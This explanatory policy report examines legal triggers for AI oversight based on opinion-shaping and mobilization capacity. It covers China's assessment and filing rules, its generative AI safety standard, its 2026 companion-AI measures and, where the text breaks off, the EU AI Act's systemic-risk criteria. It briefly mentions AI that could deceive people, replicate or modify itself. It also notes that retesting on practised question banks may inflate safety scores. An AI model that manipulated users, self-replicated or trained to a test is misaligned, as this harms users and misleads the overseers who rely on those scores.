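# Using an AI system's capacity to shape opinion or mobilize people as a legal trigger for oversight

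## What such a trigger has to do

A legal trigger is a condition that, once met, obliges a provider to undergo or carry out a review. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of US banks, which come under closer scrutiny by the Federal Reserve once they have $250 billion or more in assets. A newer group of triggers in AI policy is based on influence over people. A provider must undergo or carry out a review if its system could change what many people believe or prefer (opinion-shaping capacity), or could get many people to take a specific action, especially together (mobilization capacity). China has a rule that explicitly names these capacities, the EU has a related rule for the most capable models, and some AI developers apply limits of this kind to their own models.

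Regulators need triggers because they cannot examine every AI system. Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, hosted over 2.4 million of them in January 2026, according to Contrary Research's profile of the site. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimated that specialist non-profits and government institutes employ perhaps only a few hundred full-time staff to evaluate the most advanced systems. Examining only the largest models helps for a while, but their number is growing too. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that by the end of 2028, 165 models would exceed the EU's threshold for training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model.

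### Six choices

Anyone who drafts a trigger makes six choices, whether or not the text spells them out.

1. The thing covered. A model is the trained program, a service is the product that people use, and a use is what someone does with it, such as running an election campaign. One model can sit behind a homework tutor and behind a tool that writes social media posts, and only a rule on services or uses can treat the two differently.
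2. The indicator, meaning the quantity or feature that decides coverage. Bommasani and colleagues sort indicators into properties of the developer (such as head count), the cost of building the model, the model's performance in tests, and its impact (such as the number of users). They advise lawmakers to start from whichever fits the purpose of the rule, and they warn against developer size, since small companies can build hugely influential models.
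3. The threshold, which is the value of the indicator at which the duty begins. Some indicators, such as whether users can forward posts to a group, have only a yes or a no and need no number. Numbers date quickly in this field, so Bommasani and colleagues want a way to replace the metric itself as well as the value.
4. The party that measures: the provider, the regulator or an outside evaluator. The provider knows the most and has the strongest reason to come out below the line. Citing experience with an AI policy in New York, Bommasani and colleagues warn that a rule may fail if each company decides alone whether it is in scope.
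5. The review that follows, which can be anything from a filing with an authority to months of testing. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, thresholds differ in function as well as in metric. Some merely sort out models for a closer look, while others help settle whether a risk is acceptable. A rough indicator may do for sorting. It is a poor basis for a ban.
6. The event that starts a new review. Providers retrain their models, let several copies work together, or add a group chat. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the phrase "shelf life" for the period in which an assessment still describes the system on offer. A trigger without this element would let a review of last year's version stand for this year's.

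### Capacity, use and effect

Capacity is what a system could do, use is what someone does with it, and effect is what happens as a result. A chatbot has a capacity if it can write a convincing appeal to any voter in that voter's own style of speech. A campaign office uses that capacity when it sends out two million such appeals, and the effect is the votes that change because of them. A system can have the capacity for years without anyone using it, and a campaign can use it without changing any votes.

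In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) draw a roughly parallel distinction for safety testing in general, using misinformation as an example. A test of the model alone can show that it produces false statements. Whether people believe those statements depends on who reads them and on whether the product marks its text as synthetic. Damage to public knowledge also depends on institutions such as fact-checkers. Weidinger and colleagues therefore call capability tests critical but insufficient.

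The evidence that AI systems can shape opinion is so far much stronger than the evidence that they do so outside the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) collects experiments in which AI-written messages and conversations shifted people's beliefs, in some cases about as much as human-written ones did. It finds only limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation outside the laboratory is widespread, or effective compared with what people write. Getting a message in front of an audience often costs more than writing it, and people may also hear opposing views in ordinary life.

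That record gives a regulator some reason to wait for effects. But effects appear only after release, they are hard to trace to one system among all the other things people read, and nobody can rerun an election. Lawmakers can also hardly impose a duty before release if it depends on a quantity that becomes measurable only afterwards, a problem Bommasani and colleagues discuss under the name "determination time". A duty to review a system before release therefore has to be based on its capacity. Use and effect can still come in later, for instance as events that start a new review.

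Lawmakers have built triggers on capacity before. US air pollution rules of 1980 counted a plant's "potential to emit", the most it could emit under its physical and operational design. *The Use of Permit Conditions to Define Potential to Emit* (Rhoads, 1980), an Environmental Protection Agency memo, dealt with a gasoline terminal that wanted to keep its potential to emit under 100 tons a year and so avoid pollution controls. The terminal had asked for a permit that capped the gasoline passing through it. Rhoads replied that such a cap could lower its potential to emit if the federal government could enforce the cap and the operator kept and reported records. By the same logic, a forwarding function that an AI provider has switched off, and is legally bound to keep off, need not count towards the capacity of its service.

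The comparison with potential to emit fails on measurement, because nobody has an equivalent formula for influence on opinion. The Texas environmental regulator, TCEQ, describes potential to emit as a theoretical calculation that may differ from actual emissions, but engineers can do that calculation by applying a standard emission factor to the terminal's throughput.

Regulators therefore fall back on observable proxies that tend to correlate with capacity. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed covering models by their potential for dangerous capabilities, but acknowledged that someone would have to assess a model before knowing whether the rule applied to it. Training compute avoids this problem because a developer can estimate it before training starts. However, it has become a worse proxy as developers rely more on later stages of training and on extra computation while the model is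 answering. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing compute thresholds leave out the computation done while answering, and would keep them only as a first screen.

An experiment on persuasion comes closer to measuring a system's capacity to shape opinion, but it is still a stand-in, because it records what volunteers did in a short session under artificial conditions. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should treat such tests as social science measurement, which means debating what a concept covers as well as whether the test captures it.

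### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and mobilization

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" as an umbrella term for influence on a belief or action that a person could, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion works through facts and sound reasons, as when a fitness coach talks a client into exercising more by explaining the proven health benefits. Manipulation bypasses the person's reasoning, as when the coach makes the client ashamed of their body. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief, as when a seller winds back the odometer of a used car. El-Sayed and colleagues chose the coach because one person may well use rational persuasion and manipulation at once, and they admit that the line between the two is hard to maintain in practice.

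Definitions also differ on intent. Anna Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, defines deception as a model's capability to "deliberately and strategically misinform a user". Intent is hard to prove in a person, and it is unclear what would prove it in a model. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulative output does not require intent. It covers output likely to convince people by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. This definition is more workable for a statute because an evaluator can check a transcript against it.

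Mobilization means getting many people to take a specific action, especially together. For example, a parent might fill the town hall by messaging everyone on the class list about a plan to close the school. The people who come may already have opposed the closure, in which case the message didn't change their minds but gave them a time, a place and the expectation that others would come. A test that measures only changes of opinion would miss this effect, so a trigger that covers both shaping opinion and mobilizing people needs separate evidence for each.

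The choice of word also determines what the trigger covers. A trigger limited to manipulation leaves out a system that influences millions of people with accurate arguments, while one that covers all persuasion includes tutoring programs and health advice.

### Reach, persuasive effect and propensity

Reach is the number of people who meet a system's output, directly or through others who pass it on. Persuasive effect is the average change in belief or behaviour that the system causes, compared with a stated control group. If $\bar{Y}_1$ is the average outcome among people who used the system and $\bar{Y}_0$ the average in the control group, then

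$$E = \bar{Y}_1 - \bar{Y}_0$$

The trigger has to specify the control group because the number depends on it. The same chatbot will look stronger against people who read nothing than against people who read a good leaflet.

A trigger has to account for both how many people a system reaches and how much it influences them. Suppose a chat service with 20 million users shifts the voting intention of 0.2 percent of them towards one party, while a specialist campaign tool reaches 50,000 people and shifts 8 percent. The chat service moves about 40,000 people and the campaign tool 4,000, yet a trigger based on persuasive effect alone would pick out only the campaign tool. These totals are rough, because they assume that an average effect from an experiment holds for everyone the system reaches, and laboratory effects may shrink in ordinary life.

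Propensity is how often a model uses a given kind of influence, for example the share of its answers that play on fear. Evaluators can measure it before release from the text of conversations, which makes it an attractive indicator. But in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) found that the frequency of manipulative behaviour did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or actions. They still count the attempt as a harm in itself, because it disregards a person's ability to decide. A regulator who agrees will want to measure propensity even if it doesn't reliably predict effects, while one who cares only about mass effects will give it less weight.

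Regulators and developers already use different indicators. China's rule covers a service if it has "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation capabilities", in the wording of Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds a set amount, but the regulator can also weigh other signs, such as the number of users. Some AI developers, including Google DeepMind, test how their models influence people and compare the results with thresholds they set themselves.

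### Two kinds of error

Any of these indicators will sometimes send a harmless system to review (a false positive) and sometimes miss a dangerous one (a false negative). Because dangerous systems are presumably rare, even a good screen will mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 services on the market could sway or mobilize many people. A screen that catches 90 percent of those 50 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest will find 45, miss 5 and produce about 500 false positives, so roughly eleven in twelve reviews will go to harmless services. A stricter screen might wrongly flag only 1 percent, which would reduce the false positives to about 100, but if it also catches only 60 percent of the dangerous services, it will miss 20 of them.

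Needless reviews take up the provider's time and can do wider harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that small companies may drop a product rather than go through an audit, and that a badly set threshold can encourage auditors to churn out low-quality work. Poor audits also weaken the review of dangerous systems. Opinion-shaping systems raise a further problem because most of what they produce is speech, much of it lawful. A duty to report to the state before offering a tool for speech can deter people who have done nothing wrong.

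Misses are harder to see than false alarms. The provider of a harmless service will complain about its review, but nobody complains about a review that never took place, and if the influence is spread thinly over millions of people, the regulator may never learn of the mistake. A regulator who responds only to complaints will therefore tend to raise the threshold. As a partial remedy, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting technically knowledgeable officials grant quick exemptions. This makes each false alarm less burdensome, so the regulator can set a lower threshold. But it doesn't reveal misses, and to find those the regulator would have to test a sample of the services below the threshold.

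## Covering services by what they let people do: China's rule

China's trigger for oversight is what a service lets its users do. A company that opens a forum, a group chat or a livestream has to assess its security and report the result to the authorities, even if nobody has used the service yet. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, first applied this requirement to news services in 2017. It has since used much the same wording in rules for other online services, and then for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI.

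### From news sites to the whole internet

The wording goes back to rules on new technology in online news, in force since 1 December 2017. DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, published an English version as *Security Assessment and Management Regulations Concerning New Technologies and New Applications* (2017). The rules require a news provider to carry out a security assessment when it adds a function with a public opinion nature or social mobilization capability, or when a change in its user numbers, functions, technology or resources leads to a major change in either quality.

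The provider had to finish its own assessment before switching the function on, then ask the national or provincial internet office for an official one within 10 working days of finishing. The office had 45 working days from receiving the full file to complete its assessment. If it found a risk that the existing safeguards didn't cover, the function stayed off until the provider had dealt with the risk. A provider that refused could lose its right to publish news updates and, eventually, its licence.

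Under the 2017 rules, officials also had to set an "assessment level" according to a technology's public opinion nature, its mobilization capacity and the resulting content risks. In principle, a more influential function would get a deeper review. But the rules contain no scale for rating public opinion nature or mobilization capacity. The CAC undertook only to issue a catalogue of technologies for assessment "at a suitable time".

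A year later the CAC extended the duty to internet services in general and dropped the levels, so a service is either covered or not. The new regulations, which took effect on 30 November 2018, apply to any "Internet information service" with public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity. DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018) gives their full text.

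### The 2018 text

Article 2 covers forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, communication groups, public accounts, short videos, live streaming, information sharing and mini-apps (small programs that run inside a larger app), as well as any "corresponding functions" in other products. A catch-all adds every other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can get the public to take part in specific activities.

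That last part sounds more threatening in one translation than in another. Rogier Creemers's translation for DigiChina refers to services that can "incite" the public to act, while the China Media Project's partial translation refers to services that can "engage social participation in particular activities". The milder wording would plainly include an app that brings neighbours together to clean a park. The app would probably fall under the regulations even with the harsher wording, which might seem to exclude it, because it is hard to organise a clean-up without a group chat or a notice board.

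An official can open an app and see whether it has a feature on the list, such as a comment box or a group chat, without running an experiment, asking for user data or knowing anything about the underlying technology. The provider can do the same before launch, which avoids the timing problem of a trigger based on effects.

Being on the list obliges a provider to carry out an assessment only when one of five events in Article 3 occurs, and Article 7 sets the deadline for each.

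| Event | When the report is due | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of a covered service, or addition of a covered function | Before launch | How far the catch-all extends |
| New technology that changes the service's functions, methods or resources | Before the change goes live | What makes the resulting change in influence "major" |
| Marked growth in users | Within 30 working days | How much growth, and over what period |
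| Spread of unlawful or harmful information that existing safeguards struggle to control | Within 30 working days | How much has to spread |
| Written notice from the internet office or the police, at city level or higher | Within 30 working days | The grounds for sending a notice |

The deadlines depend on what a provider can know at the time. A provider knows its service's functions and technology before launch, so a report triggered by these is due before launch. Growth and the spread of harmful posts can be seen only once the service is in use, so those reports come afterwards. The regulations thus combine capacity with use, and capacity determines who has to report at the start.

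The regulations set no numerical threshold for the user-growth event. Growth must be marked and must lead to a major change in the service's public opinion properties or mobilization capacity. Suppose a forum grows from 200,000 users to 260,000 by spring and to 400,000 by autumn. A cautious provider might report in spring and a bold one might not report at all, and nothing in the text settles which one has misread it. The 30 working days run from the moment the event occurs, but without a number nobody can say when that was. That deadline is the only quantity in the regulations' 17 articles, apart from the date they take effect.

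Article 5 sets out what the provider has to assess, under eight points:

1. whether it has enough security staff and content reviewers for the service it runs;
2. how it verifies users' real identities and keeps their registration details;
3. how it logs accounts, times of use, network addresses, devices and what users post;
4. how it prevents unlawful and harmful content in user names, group names, posts, reposts and comments, and keeps records of it;
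5. its technical means of protecting personal data, stopping harmful information from spreading and avoiding a loss of control over social mobilization;
6. how it handles complaints and reports from the public;
7. how it gives technical and data support to the internet regulator;
8. how it gives such support to the police and the state security bodies.

The list mentions mobilization once, under the fifth point, as something for the provider to control. None of the eight points requires an estimate of how many people a post can reach, whether the service changes anyone's opinion, or how many people have turned up somewhere because of it. Influence is the reason a service is reviewed, but it plays little part in the review itself. A hobby forum with 5,000 members and a video platform with 50 million go through the same eight points, and although the platform needs more moderators, neither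 has to work out how influential it is.

The China Media Project reads this as deliberate. In its view, the "security risks" in the regulations come from the online population itself, and the aim is to make the internet politically safer for the government. The last two points on the list support that reading, as do the identity checks and the logs. DigiChina's foreword instead stresses that the regulations place no new limits on what individuals may post, and that a regulator that looks at outcomes can compare how different companies solve the same problem and then revise its own approach. The two accounts are compatible, since the first is about purpose and the second about technique. A regulator in another country could adopt Articles 2 and 3 without Article 5, because a list of functions and events can trigger any kind of review, including one with no duty to hand data to the police.

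The provider may do the assessment itself or hire an outside body. It submits the report through a national online platform to the local internet office and the police. They review the report on paper, and can order the provider to redo the assessment and inspect the company on site. If a service seems to pose a fairly serious risk to national security or public order, provincial authorities bring in experts. Officials therefore do most of the sorting of serious cases from trivial ones at their own discretion, after the trigger has already applied.

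### The same words for algorithms and generative AI

Later rules use the same phrase without specifying how to measure it. The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover the systems that choose what people see in news feeds, short-video apps, search results and online shops. If such a service has public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file the algorithm with the authorities, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey of China's AI rules by Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun.

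Filing means getting onto an official register. Asia Growth Partners, a consultancy, describes the steps. Within 10 working days of starting the service, the provider submits its name, the form of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the text it plans to publish. The CAC then has 30 working days to issue a number or refuse with reasons. The provider must report any later changes within 10 working days.

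The rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023. They cover services that generate text, voices, images or virtual characters, and they extend the filing duty to "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology to service operators. Including suppliers makes sense because a small company running a public-facing service may know little about the underlying model.

The CAC's April 2023 draft measures on generative AI would have required a security assessment before the launch of any generative AI product for the public. The final measures, in force since 15 August 2023, limit this requirement to services with public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity, and Article 17 requires their providers to follow "relevant provisions of the state". Zhong Lun's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)*, a guide by a Chinese law firm, describes two plausible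 readings of that phrase, one covering only the 2018 regulations and the other also covering every other rule with a similar assessment.

The final version is worded much more narrowly than the draft, but the difference in practice is probably small because officials read the phrase so broadly. According to the law firm Zhong Lun, it covers virtually every product with a function for exchanging information online. That is a practitioner's impression, and a law firm has some interest in telling clients that they need to comply, but it fits Article 2, whose catch-all has no obvious limit. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time is not on the 2018 list and gives nobody a public platform, yet chatbots are now the core of the filing system.

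The same guide shows that the burden can grow a great deal while the trigger stays the same. An ordinary assessment under the 2018 regulations involves filling in forms on the national platform, and approval generally takes no more than a month. In 2023 the CAC began to demand far more from developers of large models, whose reports normally ran to over a hundred pages. Zhong Lun remarks that this tougher version seemed to lack a clear statutory basis. The regulator had decided that these services needed closer review, although their developers had crossed no new threshold. That decision may well have been sensible, but companies could not have predicted it from the text of the regulations.

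### Who files, who registers and who stays out

The CAC's notice of 20 November 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), sets out the two current ways into the system for generative AI. Generative AI services complete a full filing with the national regulator. An application or function that directly calls the capabilities of a model already on file, such as through a programming interface, only has to register with the local internet office. Once the application or function is online, the provider must show users the model's name and its filing or registration number, in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

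*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), a February 2024 document that supports the 2023 measures and is available in translation in the law archive AGORA, closes the gap between the two routes. It requires a provider that builds on another company's foundation model to choose one already on file. Small companies therefore get a lighter procedure, and the regulator can still examine the model they all share.

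The system mainly excludes tools that are not offered to the public. The AGORA text defines a generative AI service as one that provides content to the public in mainland China, so a bank's internal drafting assistant would not count. This exemption is sensible for a rule about mass influence, although a campaign organisation could use an in-house tool to write messages for millions of people who never use the tool themselves.

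By 31 October 2026, according to the CAC's notice, 1,245 services had completed a filing and 955 applications had registered. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 for the end of 2025, so the register gained 497 filings and 520 registrations in ten months. Registrations are now growing faster than filings, with 224 added in September and October compared with 133 filings.

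Because of this growth, more and more products reach the regulator by the light route. One thorough review of a shared model can cover hundreds of applications, which saves a lot of work. But much of a product's influence comes from what the developer adds to the model, such as a persona, a mailing list or a share button. The notice treats a homework tutor and a tool for mass-producing social media posts the same way if both call the same model. Local offices may examine the second more closely, but the trigger does not require it.

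The new filings also show that the phrase now covers services very different from forums and chat rooms. Three of the 133 ran generative AI on the user's phone, and another was a companion service designed to imitate a human. Over the same two months, only one provider changed the details of an existing filing, out of more than a thousand on the register. Developers update their models far more often than that. Either few updates count as a change to the filing, or the reassessments happen somewhere the notice doesn't cover. In both cases, an outsider can't tell from the register whether a review still describes the current system.

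Under the 2018 regulations, a provider that skips its assessment faces mild penalties. Officials who discover this first tell the provider to do the assessment. If it refuses, they publish a warning on the national platform that the service carries security risks, and they place the company under supervision. They punish it only if they find unlawful activity. This leniency makes practical sense, since it would be harsh to fine a company for missing a threshold that no one has defined.

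The authorities have also applied the regulations to whole types of product. According to Zhong Lun, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security cited them in 2021 when ordering stricter assessment of voice-based social media and deepfake technology. It is harder to establish how often individual providers face consequences for ignoring the duty. The CAC's notice gives totals for the services that got through, but not for refusals, withdrawals or penalties. It also does not estimate how many services should have filed, so the 2,200 entries show that the system is large but not whether it is complete.

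### What the generative AI standard tests

The tests that follow the trigger might separate strong systems from weak ones, even if the trigger itself doesn't. China's national standard for generative AI services took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). According to its introduction, the standard is aimed mainly at services with public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities, and supports filing and registration. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei helped draft the standard, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

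The standard recommends these tests and pass marks:

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content in answers | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by hand, 1,000 by software | 90% of answers free of all 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |
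| Training data, for each type such as text or images | None | 4,000 items by hand, 10% of the data by software | 96% acceptable by hand, 98% by software |

The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include incitement to subvert state power, incitement of separatism, and false and harmful information. Nine concern discrimination. Five concern commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven concern the rights of other people, such as privacy and reputation. The remaining two are inaccuracy and unreliability in sensitive fields such as medicine. The question bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the others. Providers update it every month.

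This is a sounder measurement than anything in the 2018 regulations. With a random sample of 1,000 answers, a pass rate near 90 percent has a margin of error of about two percentage points. The cap on refusals is also useful, because a model could otherwise get a perfect safety score by refusing every question. The cap applies to questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, as well as gender and health.

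The standard has weaknesses even on its own terms. It suggests that developers optimize the model using a bank of risky questions and then retest it, so a good score may partly reflect practice on similar questions. In its introductory note, CSET also doubts whether the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

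The more basic limitation is that all these tests assess text, images and other content, not the effect on an audience. If a model writes a flyer urging parents to attend a meeting about a school closure, the assessor checks whether the flyer contains any of the 31 risks, but not whether it persuades anyone that the closure is a mistake or brings one more parent to the meeting. The categories on incitement come closest to covering mobilization, but there too the assessor marks only whether certain content is present. An assessor would therefore fail a clumsy call to overthrow the state and pass a lawful appeal that moves a million people.

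The 2024 document also has a sentence about another kind of influence, which tells providers to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. However, that sentence is in Chapter 4 of the AGORA text, while the safety assessment covers Chapters 5 to 8, and the document set no question bank or pass mark for deception.

A regulator who uses the standard's results therefore learns which models produce forbidden content and how often. This is somewhat relevant to risk, since a model that readily writes incitement is easier to misuse, but it cannot replace an estimate of how much a model can persuade or mobilize people.

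### User numbers in the rules on companion AI

In 2026, China put a number into law for one kind of service. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other authorities issued interim measures on human-like interaction services on 10 April, effective 15 July. The measures cover AI that imitates a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service bots, question-answering tools, work assistants, educational services and research tools, unless these involve such interaction (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

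Article 22 lists the events that oblige a provider to assess the service and report to the provincial internet office. A complete Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), gives them as follows:

- the provider launches a human-like service or adds such functions to an existing one;
- new technology brings about a major change in the service;
- the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
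- there is a security risk that may affect national security or the public interest;
- another circumstance arises that the authorities have specified.

A provincial or national office can also demand an assessment by sending a notice.

This is recognisably the 2018 list, with a specific number of users in place of "marked growth". Han Kun (2025), commenting on the draft, noted that a company can easily tell whether it has reached a given number of users, while "major change" and a possible effect on national security remain open to interpretation. The final version kept both of these vague events as well as the user threshold.

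Every covered service already needs an assessment at launch, so the user threshold only adds a second assessment once a service has found an audience. The second assessment comes early, since 100,000 users are roughly one in 14,000 of China's population. The rule sets no higher user threshold, even for a service that reaches a hundred million active users. Provincial offices do review the written assessment reports each year, and the other events can still trigger a new assessment.

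A count of users also doesn't measure how much time people spend with the service. If 100,000 people talk to one companion for ten minutes a month and another 100,000 talk to a different one for two hours a day, both services reach the threshold, although the second has about 360 times as many hours to influence its users. Article 23 requires the provider's assessment to cover usage time and users' ages as well as the number of users. A reviewer can therefore see the usage time, but no duty depends on it.

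The measures address manipulation more directly than the older rules do. Article 8 forbids providers from leading users into unreasonable decisions through emotional manipulation or similar means, where this harms their lawful interests. It also forbids excessive flattery that creates dependence and damages a user's real relationships. Yet the assessment in Article 23 again examines the provider's precautions, without testing how often a companion manipulates users or how well the manipulation works. Its other headings are safety measures, training data, the handling of users in extreme distress, protection of minors and elderly people, complaints, and the correction of known problems.

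Enforcement is firmer than in 2018. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filing, and they can refuse to list, attach a warning to, suspend or remove an app that breaks the rules. Where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities can issue a warning, order corrections and stop the service from signing up new users. In serious cases they can shut the service down and add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if people's life or health has been harmed. The maximum fine, about $30,000 by Latham & Watkins' conversion, is so small for a large company that removal from the app stores would hurt it far more.

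The legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the measures need to define their core concepts and the regulated parties more clearly. They propose combining a general definition with a list of examples, as Article 2 of the 2018 regulations does. They also propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers and a risk evaluation before launch. These changes would make it clearer who is covered, and the evaluation could in principle include a measure of influence.

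### Changes in 2026

In July 2026 the CAC published a new draft of the basic regulation on internet information services, one of the legal foundations of the 2018 regulations, and took comments until 2 August. The draft would expand the regulation from 27 articles to 94 and bring two decades of separate platform rules into a single framework, according to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026). A new section on "intelligent information services" would require labels on AI-generated content, forbid providers from forcing such services on users, and ban the use of algorithms to disrupt online opinion, according to the business news outlet Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026).

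The 2018 regulations impose a duty on services based on what they can do, while the draft ban would prohibit a particular use of an algorithm. The ban would not need to set a minimum reach, but someone would have to decide what counts as disrupting opinion. "Disrupting" could cover an unwelcome public debate as easily as a network of fake accounts.

Other drafts extend the existing method to new products. Rules on digital virtual humans, such as computer-generated presenters, would again require security assessments and algorithm filing, according to Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services*. The comment period closed on 6 May 2026. The CAC's notice of November 2026 still requires providers of generative AI with public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity to file or register, in the same words as before.

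Measures on ethics review issued in spring 2026 extend the idea back to research and development. An organisation that develops models, applications or systems able to mobilize public opinion and guide social consciousness does its own ethics review, and the responsible authority then arranges a second review by experts. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), also lawyers at Han Kun, suggest in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that large-scale virtual presenters and AI opinion leaders could be covered. To avoid duplication, the second review can be dropped if the project already goes through a filing, registration or licensing procedure that makes ethics a condition of approval.

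China's method can't rely on functions alone while a model is still in development. There may be no forum, group chat or users yet, so an official can't settle the question by opening the app. Somebody has to judge what the model itself would be able to do, and the measures, as Duan and colleagues describe them, specify no quantity to help with that judgement.

### Wide coverage and little ranking

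A trigger based on functions rarely misses services that could sway or mobilize many people, and those misses are the hardest mistakes to detect. In the earlier example of a market of 10,000 services, 50 could do this. If the phrase covers practically all 10,000, practically all of the 50 end up on the register. A provider can't avoid registration by training a smaller model or performing badly in a persuasion experiment, and has to look for other gaps, such as the exemption for tools that aren't open to the public.

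The drawback is that 199 of every 200 reviews go to services that pose no such danger. This is tolerable when a review is a form and a month's wait, but it becomes burdensome if every service has to produce a hundred pages. A regulator who asks for less from everyone will also get less from the 50 that do pose the danger. China has dealt with this by informally varying the burden, with light registration for applications, ordinary assessments for most platforms and long reports for model developers. That sorts services by their place in the supply chain, which is a rough guide to influence at best. An application with millions of users can be more influential than a little-known filed model.

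Because the rule sets no numerical thresholds, officials have discretion over which services it covers. They can respond to a new kind of product within weeks, as they did with voice-based social media, and providers can't design a service to fall just below a threshold. But a provider has no way to show that it is outside the rule, and a court would have little basis for deciding the question if the provider tried. Article 3 makes this worse by letting an office demand an assessment from a covered service by written notice, without giving a reason. Where the service carries political speech, an official can therefore single out a provider for what its users say, even though the trigger refers only to what the service lets them do.

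Judging by the companion rules, some of this vagueness seems to have been avoidable. Registered and active users are easy to count, and in 2018 the CAC could have put a similar number into the event for user growth. It would have been much harder to set a number for the other half of that event, the "major change" in public opinion properties or mobilization capacity, because no Chinese rule or standard yet provides a way to measure either.

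## Covering models by what they can do: the EU's systemic-risk criteria

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to models as well as finished products, so it can cover a model that has no group chat, forum or users yet. It first selects the most capable or most far-reaching general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and are built into other companies' products. Persuasion plays almost no part in this selection. Only the providers of the selected models then have to examine how well those models could manipulate people.

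### How a model enters the class

The Act calls the selected models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Springlex's *Article 51*, an annotated copy of the law, gives the Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the companies that build on it and their customers.

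Mass manipulation could easily have that kind of impact and spread that way. Its link to high-impact capabilities is harder to show, because a model might be good at manipulating people without being among the most advanced models at anything else.

The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, sets out two ways for a model to enter the class. A model qualifies if suitable tools, indicators and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A model also qualifies if the Commission, the EU's executive, decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

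Developers can estimate training compute with a common rule of thumb:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about $1.02 \times 10^{25}$ operations, just over the threshold.

The provider can do this calculation before training starts, so the Act requires it to notify the Commission early. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it must do so within two weeks of meeting the capability condition or learning that its model will meet it. It may contest the classification at the same time by arguing that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments poorly substantiated, it rejects them and the model remains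 classified as a systemic risk. A test showing that the model is weak at persuasion would not be enough, because the provider has to rule out every systemic risk, including help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act for the second route. Prighter's *Annex XIII* and the Future of Life Institute reproduce them.

| Criterion in Annex XIII | What it can show about influence on people |
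|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Very little |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | Very little |
| (c) Training compute, or the cost, time or energy of training | A rough sign of general ability |
| (d) Types of input and output, such as text or images | Whether the model can address people through text, speech or video |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Potentially a lot, but the text mentions no test of persuasion |
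| (f) Impact on the EU market through reach, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | How many companies might pass its output on |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | How many people it reaches directly, with no threshold set |

The threshold of 10,000 business users creates a presumption about only one criterion, so a model that passes it does not enter the class automatically. The European Commission must still make the overall assessment described in its *Recital 111*. In guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive for designation.

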